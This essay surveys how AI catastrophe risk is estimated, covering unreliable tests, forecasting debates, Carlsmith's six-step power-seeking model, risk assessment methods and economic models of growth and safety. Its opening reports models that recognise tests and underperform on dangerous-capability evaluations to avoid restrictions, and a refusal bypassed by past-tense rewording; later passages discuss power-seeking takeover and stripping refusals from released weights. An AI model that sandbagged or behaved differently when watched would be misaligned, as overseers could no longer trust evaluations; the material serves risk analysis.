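Test results also poorly predict how models behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Small changes in wording can matter too, since some models that refused a harmful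 request would answer it when researchers put it in the past tense.

Rare failures would be hard to find even with perfect tests. A company would need about three million realistic trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If people used the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day. Most would be harmless, but those that could start a catastrophe would be much rarer and therefore even harder to find.

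The calculation also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, three million clean results are no evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers can design more realistic tests, but they can't easily prove that a model hasn't recognised them as tests.

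Monitoring models in use could make up for some of this. But several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an account of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Tests can still provide evidence of danger, because a model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can do so, even if the test was flawed. A test that finds no danger is much less informative, and will become even less so if models get better at recognising tests. Bengio's team notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, and that computer scientists can't yet offer comparable guarantees for AI.

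### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these problems are serious enough that governments should not base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. In their 2024 essay, they argue that if a democratic government wants to restrict what people can do, for example by banning the release of open AI models that anyone can download, it has to give reasons that people can examine. A probability is not such a reason, and if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

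According to the essay, past cases can't supply a probability of extinction from AI because there is no suitable reference class. A reliable theory could justify a precise figure. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the odds of catching a suspect at exactly two in three because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

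Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these judgements are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to spend their time forecasting it. They also suspect that giving a high number has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

Finally, when governments use these numbers in a cost-benefit analysis, they multiply the probability of a disaster by the loss, so the same disaster counts a hundred times as heavily at 1% as at 0.01%. The choice between these probabilities could decide whether halting AI development looks sensible, and nobody can justify either. Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15% as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic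 only if it were about a thousand times smaller.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who leave out numbers are still guessing. Calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and as vague as Anthropic's ratings of "low". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts numbers on his own argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) because he thinks they communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to say where they disagree.

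Forecasts can also be useful when they change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February, after weeks of confident newspaper articles on both sides. A similar rise in estimates of AI risk could alert governments to new evidence. The comparison is limited because forecasters could watch Russian troops gather at the border, had earlier invasions to learn from, and found out within weeks whether they were right.

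A more damaging reply is that unreliable estimates do not show the risk is small. If nobody can tell whether the probability is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can rule out 10%. A reader made a related point in a comment on the essay. If existential risks are too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could know, as they claim, that restricting AI development would probably increase them.

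On the question of bias, they mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set this aside because they think people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their numbers. This principle is reasonable when the restrictions are burdensome and the people who want to be left alone endanger only themselves. It is less convincing when an AI company's decisions could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Those people could equally ask the company to justify its belief that the danger is small.

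Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on precision. No available method can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures has very weak support. They are also right that averaging many people's guesses doesn't turn them into a measurement. Governments can reasonably ask what evidence supports a forecast and how far informed people disagree with it, since two estimates of 5% may deserve very different amounts of trust.

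The defenders are right that forecasts can show where people disagree and what evidence would change their minds, even if the probabilities are badly wrong. This requires forecasters to explain their reasoning and answer the same question each time. But arguing about whether forecasts are reliable cannot establish whether governments should restrict AI. That depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof when the risk is unknown, which is a question about fairness and freedom that better forecasts would not answer.

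## Can step-by-step risk models do better than expert judgement?

A forecaster who gives only a single number for the chance of an AI catastrophe leaves others to guess where it came from. A risk model shows more of the reasoning by breaking the catastrophe into steps. Each step has a conditional probability, the chance that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the chance of the whole sequence. For three steps A, B and C:

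P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The arithmetic is sound, so any error comes from the choice of steps or from the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The standard example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power to such systems by 2070.

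| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
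| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a reason for each figure. He thought the incentives would probably be strong because planning helps with many tasks, but saw a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead. He expected a system's goals to be hard to control, but expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He thought people were more likely than not to stop the problem from growing into a complete loss of human power, even after it had caused $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

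Modest changes to these figures have a large combined effect. Keeping the last step at 95% and raising each of the others by 10 percentage points gives a total of 12%, while lowering each of them by 10 points gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step's probability is 40% or 50%, yet such differences can change the total almost sevenfold. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind.

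In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He published only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he revised.

Readers can update the model themselves. By late 2026 it was much easier to believe that people would be able to build such systems by 2070. Raising the probability of this from 65% to 95% increases the total to 7.5% if the other figures stay the same. But those figures might change too. Carlsmith was hopeful about safety partly because researchers had 50 years to make progress, and they would have far less time if the systems arrived by 2030.

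### Missing routes and guessed steps

A chain of steps can understate the risk because it follows only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. It also leaves out cases in which AI takes power without every step happening. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

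The number of steps also affects the estimate. People are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each step they add tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. The bias runs the other way when the steps are things that must go right. If someone lists five things that all have to happen for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and gives each an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. Carlsmith tested for these effects by cutting his argument to three steps and by rewriting it in terms of things going well. He got about 5% each time, but he already knew the result of his six-step version.

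A model can also overestimate or underestimate the risk because each step is a guess. Carlsmith took his 65% from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. He also warned that he had discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared ways of estimating existential risks in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, first published in 2020. Every estimate of AI risk in their review relied on subjective opinion. They rated each method informally on four criteria, and the table shows their ratings for four methods. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. A Bayesian network records how the probability of each event depends on others, so it can allow for shared causes.

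| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use for small research groups | Usefulness for policy and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models, including chains of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, a simple step-by-step model is hardly better than one person's judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox mention two teams that used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from influenza research, and whose answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would then fail.

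Bayesian networks rate much better, but nobody had applied them directly to existential risk when the chapter came out, so the rating reflects their promise. The chapter also recommends wider use of structured methods for collecting expert opinion. In one such method, the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A careful survey of experts may therefore be better than a crude model.

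### Using ranges instead of single numbers

A model can use a range of values for each step. A health economist tried this with Carlsmith's model in an entry to an essay contest on AI risk. The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject for the probability of each step, without Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. The economist assumed that someone would build AGI and counted only catastrophes in which AI was out of control. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Toby Ord and two colleagues had used the same method to study why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

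Multiplying the average answers to the survey gave a risk of 18.7%. But more than half of the simulations gave less than 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more.

Most results were low because the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so a single low answer greatly reduces the total and high answers can't raise it again. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves that total unchanged. A few simulations gave very high results, which pulled the mean up to 9.65%.

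The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds. The calculation converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. Very low probabilities lower this average much more than they lower an ordinary mean.

Readers objected that 1.6% is not the probability anyone should act on. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the overall chance of disaster is about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. The economist preferred a geometric mean because geometric means have worked well for combining different people's forecasts of the same event. But the ordinary mean, which was six times as high, is a better guide to how much to spend on prevention.

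Another problem was that mixing different people's answers lowered the estimates. If an optimist gives 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead chooses between their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose to 17.3% and the headline figure to 2.3%. In a separate check, removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the headline figure to about 7%.

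The essay showed that a moderate average can hide a large chance that the risk is very low and a small chance that it is very high, but it did not establish that the risk of catastrophe is 1.6%.

### What engineers do for nuclear plants

Engineers usually assess nuclear plants with probabilistic risk assessment, which maps many routes to an accident instead of a single chain. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as its first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. If an accident requires several failures together, engineers multiply their conditional probabilities. If any one of several independent failures would be enough, they use the same calculation that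 turns annual risks into a cumulative risk.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that two emergency pumps each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 10 million years. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the risk is 11 times as high. Giving each pump its own supply would then cut the risk by almost 90%, while making the pumps themselves ten times as reliable would cut it by only 9%. Separate supplies would be the better safeguard even if the engineers had badly misjudged how often the pipe breaks.

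AI is harder to analyse this way. A power grid has generators, cables and switches whose failure rates engineers can measure or model, but nobody can divide a language model into parts like these. Developers also keep retraining their models, and a capable system may fail in ways nobody predicted.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) changes the method to allow for these problems. An assessor begins with a list of features rather than a few familiar disaster stories. The features include what the system can do, what specialised knowledge it has, what it can reach or act on, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, the assessor asks how it could cause harm through the system's competence or incompetence, and how it might combine with other features.

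The assessor then traces routes to harm in both directions. For an AI agent that is good at hacking, the assessor could work forwards from its skills to a blackout, and backwards from a blackout to the knowledge and access the agent would need. Safety tests and evidence from similar systems help show which routes are realistic.

Assessors next estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Wisakanto and her colleagues ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has no long record of failures from which to calculate exact figures. Assessors use reference scales to choose a band, and record their evidence, assumptions and doubts. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which decision-makers weigh alongside other evidence and their own rules about acceptable risk.

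This procedure makes it harder to overlook a danger or hide an assumption, and another assessor can check the work. But it can't supply the missing failure rates. If the probability of each of three steps in a route is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product of those probabilities is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000, however carefully the assessor has documented it.

### Scenarios for insurers

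A model can include only the dangers that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard, proposes a way to find more of them, based on a US terrorism insurance programme which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., with the wind blowing from the southwest.

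For AI, one team would write catastrophe scenarios in similar detail, including what might have prevented each disaster or limited its damage. Insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates. For example, an event expected once in 1,000 years that would cost $500 billion adds $500 million a year to expected losses. The teams would repeat the process, gradually adding events they had not previously imagined.

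Carpenter and his colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to remain independent of each other. This makes sense because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may start to think it likely. Detail can also make an implausible story easier to reject, by exposing everything that would have to happen. But any exact scenario is extremely unlikely, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of a group of similar events. Deciding which events belong in the group brings back the reference-class problem.

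Step-by-step modelling should produce a longer list of dangers, though some will always be missing. Its probabilities are less reliable than the list, because there are no past insurance claims for AI catastrophes to estimate them from, as there are for car accidents and fires.

### What AI risk models still lack

The most recent overview of these problems, a September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues, mainly covers AI-assisted attacks and some forms of loss of control. Researchers have not agreed which kind of model suits which risk. When two groups use different model structures for the same risk, it is difficult even to compare their results.

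Most current models also treat their inputs as independent without good reason. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and there is a 50% chance that an AI system can do each one. The chance that it can do all five is about 3% if the abilities are unrelated, but 50% if they all depend on one underlying skill. Modellers could estimate these connections, but five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and there is little data on any of them.

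Most models assume a fixed attack and defence, but real attackers change tactics and defenders respond, sometimes within hours. The models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so participants in the workshop behind the paper thought many of the models give lower bounds on the risk. That holds only if the estimates within each scenario are sound, because overly pessimistic ones could make the total too high.

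Modellers can't get the missing probabilities from test scores, so they turn to experts, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Some modellers have tried using language models as simulated experts, whose estimates can be close to those of human experts. But AI systems are then judging the danger from AI systems, and developers' training choices may influence the answers.

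The most serious weakness of these models is that nobody can check their overall risk estimates. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but AI risk models predict catastrophes that have never happened. Researchers can test whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change, but a model can pass that test and still be wrong.

There is no good evidence that step-by-step models estimate the overall probability of a catastrophe better than expert judgement does. Most of their numbers come from the same experts, and the models add assumptions about how the steps fit together.

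### Finding the assumptions that matter

Models are more useful for showing why people disagree, which comparing their overall estimates would not reveal. In the health economist's survey, self-described experts gave higher overall estimates than the other respondents, and almost all of the difference came from one step. The self-described experts put the chance of containing an AI system that was trying to take power at about one in four, while the others put it at about one in two. Whether containment would work was also one of the questions that best separated the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones.

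Listing the steps also shows where evidence is missing, even before anyone assigns probabilities. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can investigate separately, such as whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and whether systems with such goals will seek power. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's last step from 90% to 100% barely changes the overall risk estimate, but raising the probability that safe systems are difficult to build from 10% to 80% multiplies it by eight. Research on that difficulty would therefore narrow the range of estimates much more than research on the last step.

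Risk models can also help people compare safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that separate four effects: more attackers, more attacks by each attacker, a better chance of success at each step, and more damage from each success. Expected damage would be about five times as large if the number of attackers, the attacks by each one, the chance that a whole attack succeeds and the damage from each success all rose by half. The effect that adds most to the risk differs between types of attack, and so does the best response. Blocking harmful requests from beginners may help most where AI creates new attackers, but it would do less where skilled criminals attack more often.

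Comparisons like this can be right even when the estimate of total risk is far off. Suppose one model puts the risk from two separate routes at 4% and 1%, and another puts it at 0.4% and 0.1%. Both imply that halving the larger risk does more good than eliminating the smaller one. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than getting the total right. It is most convincing when the models rest on different assumptions, because models that all leave out the same route could all lead to the wrong choice of safeguard.

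A ranking is enough to choose between safeguards that cost about the same. Deciding whether an expensive safeguard is worth having is harder, because the models disagree about how much risk it would remove. In this example, halving the larger risk removes two percentage points according to one model and a fifth of a point according to the other.

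## How does preparation change the probability?

Comparing safeguards makes sense only because people can change the risk from AI. They have much less influence over an asteroid, and astronomers can calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth if nobody interferes. AI has no such baseline probability, because the danger comes from systems that people choose to build, train, connect to other systems and release.

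### Four kinds of preparation

Preparation can prevent a harmful event, detect it early, contain it or help society recover. The table sorts examples from Bengio and colleagues under these headings.

| Purpose | Attack with an engineered disease | Attack on computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences | Users need a second proof of identity to log in |
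| Detect | Early-warning networks look for outbreaks | AI developers look for users who are planning attacks |
| Contain | Health services trace contacts and quarantine the infected | Operators cut off infected machines from the rest |
| Recover | Governments stockpile vaccines and antibiotics | Organisations restore their systems from offline backups |

Only prevention stops the event from happening at all, but other kinds of preparation can still lower the probability of a global catastrophe, because the definition depends on how many people die. If an outbreak would have killed 12% of humanity but quarantines and vaccines limit deaths to 3%, it is still a terrible disaster but falls below the 10% threshold.

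*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for putting more effort into reducing the harm from AI systems once they are widespread. Controlling which systems exist and who can use them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and restrictions block useful applications along with harmful ones.

This approach would help less against a permanent loss of human control. Nobody could recover from that, so preparation would have to work earlier, through prevention, detection or containment. Even for misuse, Bengio's team found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI-related harms.

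### When safeguards fail together

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers use several. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask, and filter what the model answers. If each safeguard stops 90% of failures and they work independently, one failure in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault that disables all three layers at once, the share of failures that gets through rises about 50-fold, to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of the shared fault would cut that share to about 2.6%.

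Safeguards can easily share faults. If a company builds two filters from the same AI model, one cleverly worded request might fool both. And when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the built-in refusals and run the model without the company's filters. DNA suppliers' checks would still work, because they don't depend on the AI developer. Three layers of protection run by different organisations may therefore protect people better than five run by one.

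### Forecasts that change the outcome

People decide how much to prepare partly on the basis of forecasts, so a forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% if people prepare and 10% if they don't, and there is a 70% chance that they will prepare. The overall risk is then 3.7%. If a forecaster publishes this figure and it alarms people enough to raise the chance of preparing to 90%, the risk falls to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. The forecast is self-defeating because publishing it makes a correct figure wrong, but it is very useful because it lowers the risk.

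A forecaster could try to allow for how people react to the forecast. If the chance of preparing rises steadily with the published figure, from 70% for a forecast of zero to 90% for a forecast of 3.7%, then a forecast of about 2.5% would be right, because it would raise the chance of preparing to about 83%, which gives a risk of 2.5%. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react. It is simpler to publish the 1% risk with preparation and the 10% risk without it separately, since neither depends on how likely people are to prepare.

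Successful preparation can also make a sound warning look like a false alarm, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose a danger would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time without preparation and 1% of the time with it. If people prepare and nothing happens, both those who believed the warning and those who thought there was never any danger will have expected that result, so it is almost no evidence of who was right. People still argue about whether the computer repairs made before the year 2000 were necessary. Better evidence would come from near misses, or from places that prepared less.

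The paradox can weaken the next response. If an apparent false alarm lowered the chance of preparing from 70% to 40%, the risk in the first example would rise from 3.7% to 6.4%.

Some warnings do harm more directly. AI powerful enough to threaten humanity may also be powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage, so a government that believes such AI is coming soon may hurry to build it first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that rapid adoption of military AI, which supporters justify as necessary for national security, can weaken safety thresholds and leave the country less secure. Military safety standards can also set precedents for civilian systems.

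If a warning sets off a race, the added risk could outweigh the warning's benefit. If the warning still raised the chance of preparing to 90%, but the race increased the risk to 3% with preparation and 20% without, the total risk would be 4.7%, higher than before the warning. A forecast that makes itself more likely to come true is self-fulfilling.

Every unconditional estimate of the risk contains a guess about how people will respond, even if the forecaster never mentions it. Two forecasters might agree that the risk is 1% with preparation and 10% without. If one thinks preparation is 90% likely and the other 30%, their overall estimates will be 1.9% and 7.3%. These estimates differ only because the forecasters disagree about how likely people are to prepare, though readers could mistake this for a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

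### Acting before the evidence is clear

Many kinds of preparation take years, so people may have to start before they know whether the danger is real. Bengio's team calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, used the same term in its first report in July. The panel put more emphasis on the danger of delay, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. UN News (2026) describes a slightly different problem, in which the evidence arrives after the technology has changed. The UN panel's agreement with the earlier safety report adds less support than agreement between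 groups with different leaders would, because Bengio led the team behind the report and co-chairs the panel.

The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and listed ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers can test AI agents in realistic environments instead of with fixed questions, look inside models for signs of dishonesty, and track what happens after release. But realistic tests are expensive, outside researchers need deeper access to private models, and companies have no common standard for analysing how people use their products without invading their privacy. Better evidence would shorten the wait, but governments would still have to decide how long it should be.

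Acting early can have serious drawbacks too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

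Some preparation is possible only before AI speeds up technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, while human decisions and institutions would speed up much less. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

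MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of these problems to future advanced AI systems, but that others will arrive before AI is good enough to help. Some opportunities may also disappear. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but a country that was clearly ahead would have little reason to sign. Their argument is urgent only if AI progress is explosive, which is uncertain. Even if progress is slower, preparation has to start early whenever a safeguard takes longer to build than the time between the warning and the danger.

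### How long a new danger takes to spread

For misuse, the warning period may last as long as a dangerous capability takes to spread. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when a capability first appears in the most advanced models, or when people can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

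The buffer ends because any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and $400,000 in five, even if the price of computing power stayed the same. Toner notes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

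This is why Toner doubts that governments could keep dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. She compares the attempt to controlling uranium in a world where building a bomb takes less and less of it. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

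People can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide release or by recognising sooner that it is coming. They can use the time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many diseases, and help power and water companies improve their computer security. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. In the later biology trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no measurable help, which suggests there was more time than she feared, at least for that danger.

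Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how quickly people can act. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were about a year behind the best private ones. If a country needs three years to put a defence in place and starts when a capability first appears in a private model, it will be exposed for two years after downloadable models catch up. Starting two years earlier would close the gap, but would mean paying for a defence against something that no AI system can yet do.

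Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together. She also limits it to misuse, because a system that escapes human control could be dangerous before it spreads to anyone else, so there might be no buffer.

### Could faster growth make people safer?

It might seem to follow that slowing technology down would always reduce the risk, by giving people more time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their economic model covers all the existential risks that people create, not only AI. It starts with the chance, *S*, that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe:

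*S* = e^(−*H*)

Here *H* is the annual risk added up over all future years. If the annual risk stays at 0.1% forever, *H* grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the annual risk falls towards zero quickly enough to keep *H* finite.

In the simplest version, the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous in every year that they exist. If the world spends 50 years at a stage with an annual risk of 0.2%, that stage adds 0.1 to *H*. Moving through it in 25 years adds only 0.05. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because the danger would never end.

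The full version adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety. Let *A* be the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and *x* the share of this that they actually consume. The annual risk is then

*h* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society can always reduce the risk by keeping its old standard of living and spending all its new wealth on safety.

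The best policy changes as people get richer. At first, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so the government accepts a growing risk. Later, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so the government spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

The risk falls fast enough for lasting survival only if γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. At a γ of 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65% less to them. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the annual risk eventually falls each year by

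*g*(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

With the illustrative values *g* = 2%, α = 1 and β = 2, this is only 0.4% a year. In the simulation, the annual risk is about 0.1% today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

These numbers illustrate the argument and don't measure the risk. The 0.1% comes from an earlier economic study, and the authors chose some other values partly to make the curve easy to see. Even with the best possible policy, the simulation gives a 35% chance of catastrophe. It also implies that governments should spend nothing on safety until the risk peaks. The authors call this feature potentially unappealing and could remove it by changing the formula.

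### When speed itself is dangerous

AI may not fit the simple version, because much of the danger could come from introducing new systems rather than living with old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. In their model, the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves the number of years it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the annual risk and doubles the total.

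The forecasters who said rapid AI progress leaves too little time to adapt were in effect saying that ζ is greater than 1. If it is, two dangerous developments in the same year would be worse than the same two spread over two years, because regulators and safety researchers would have to deal with both at once.

A good policy response could offset this. In the model, once a society has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. But the limit is this high only if one safety measure protects against many dangers at once. Testing waste water for new diseases works like this, since it costs the same however many risky experiments are under way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

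The result also depends on governments choosing the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which governments don't, and safety improves on a fixed schedule whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology enough can then reduce the chance of lasting survival to zero. For AI, this would be like making models more capable without speeding up safety research.

Real policy seems far from ideal. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without special weight for future generations. Wealth may not fix this. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the model, pointed out that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of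 p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, raises a problem specific to AI, which is that people may never take the measures they could have afforded if advanced systems acquire fixed goals before people recognise the danger.

The model is therefore a good argument against stopping technology forever, but a weak one against slowing AI for a while. During a pause, the world is still exposed to other dangers. If those carry an annual risk of 0.1%, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk. The pause would still lower the overall risk if safety research during that time cut a one-off risk from AI from 5% to 2.5%, but not if it cut the risk only to 4.5%.

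Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for targeted measures, such as speeding up vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens. In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. This conclusion is about technology as a whole, and the safest rate for AI could be very different.

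### How much is preparation worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output (GDP) per person, about $85,000. The calculation counts only people alive today.

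What people should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice in Jones's model satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of a person's annual consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

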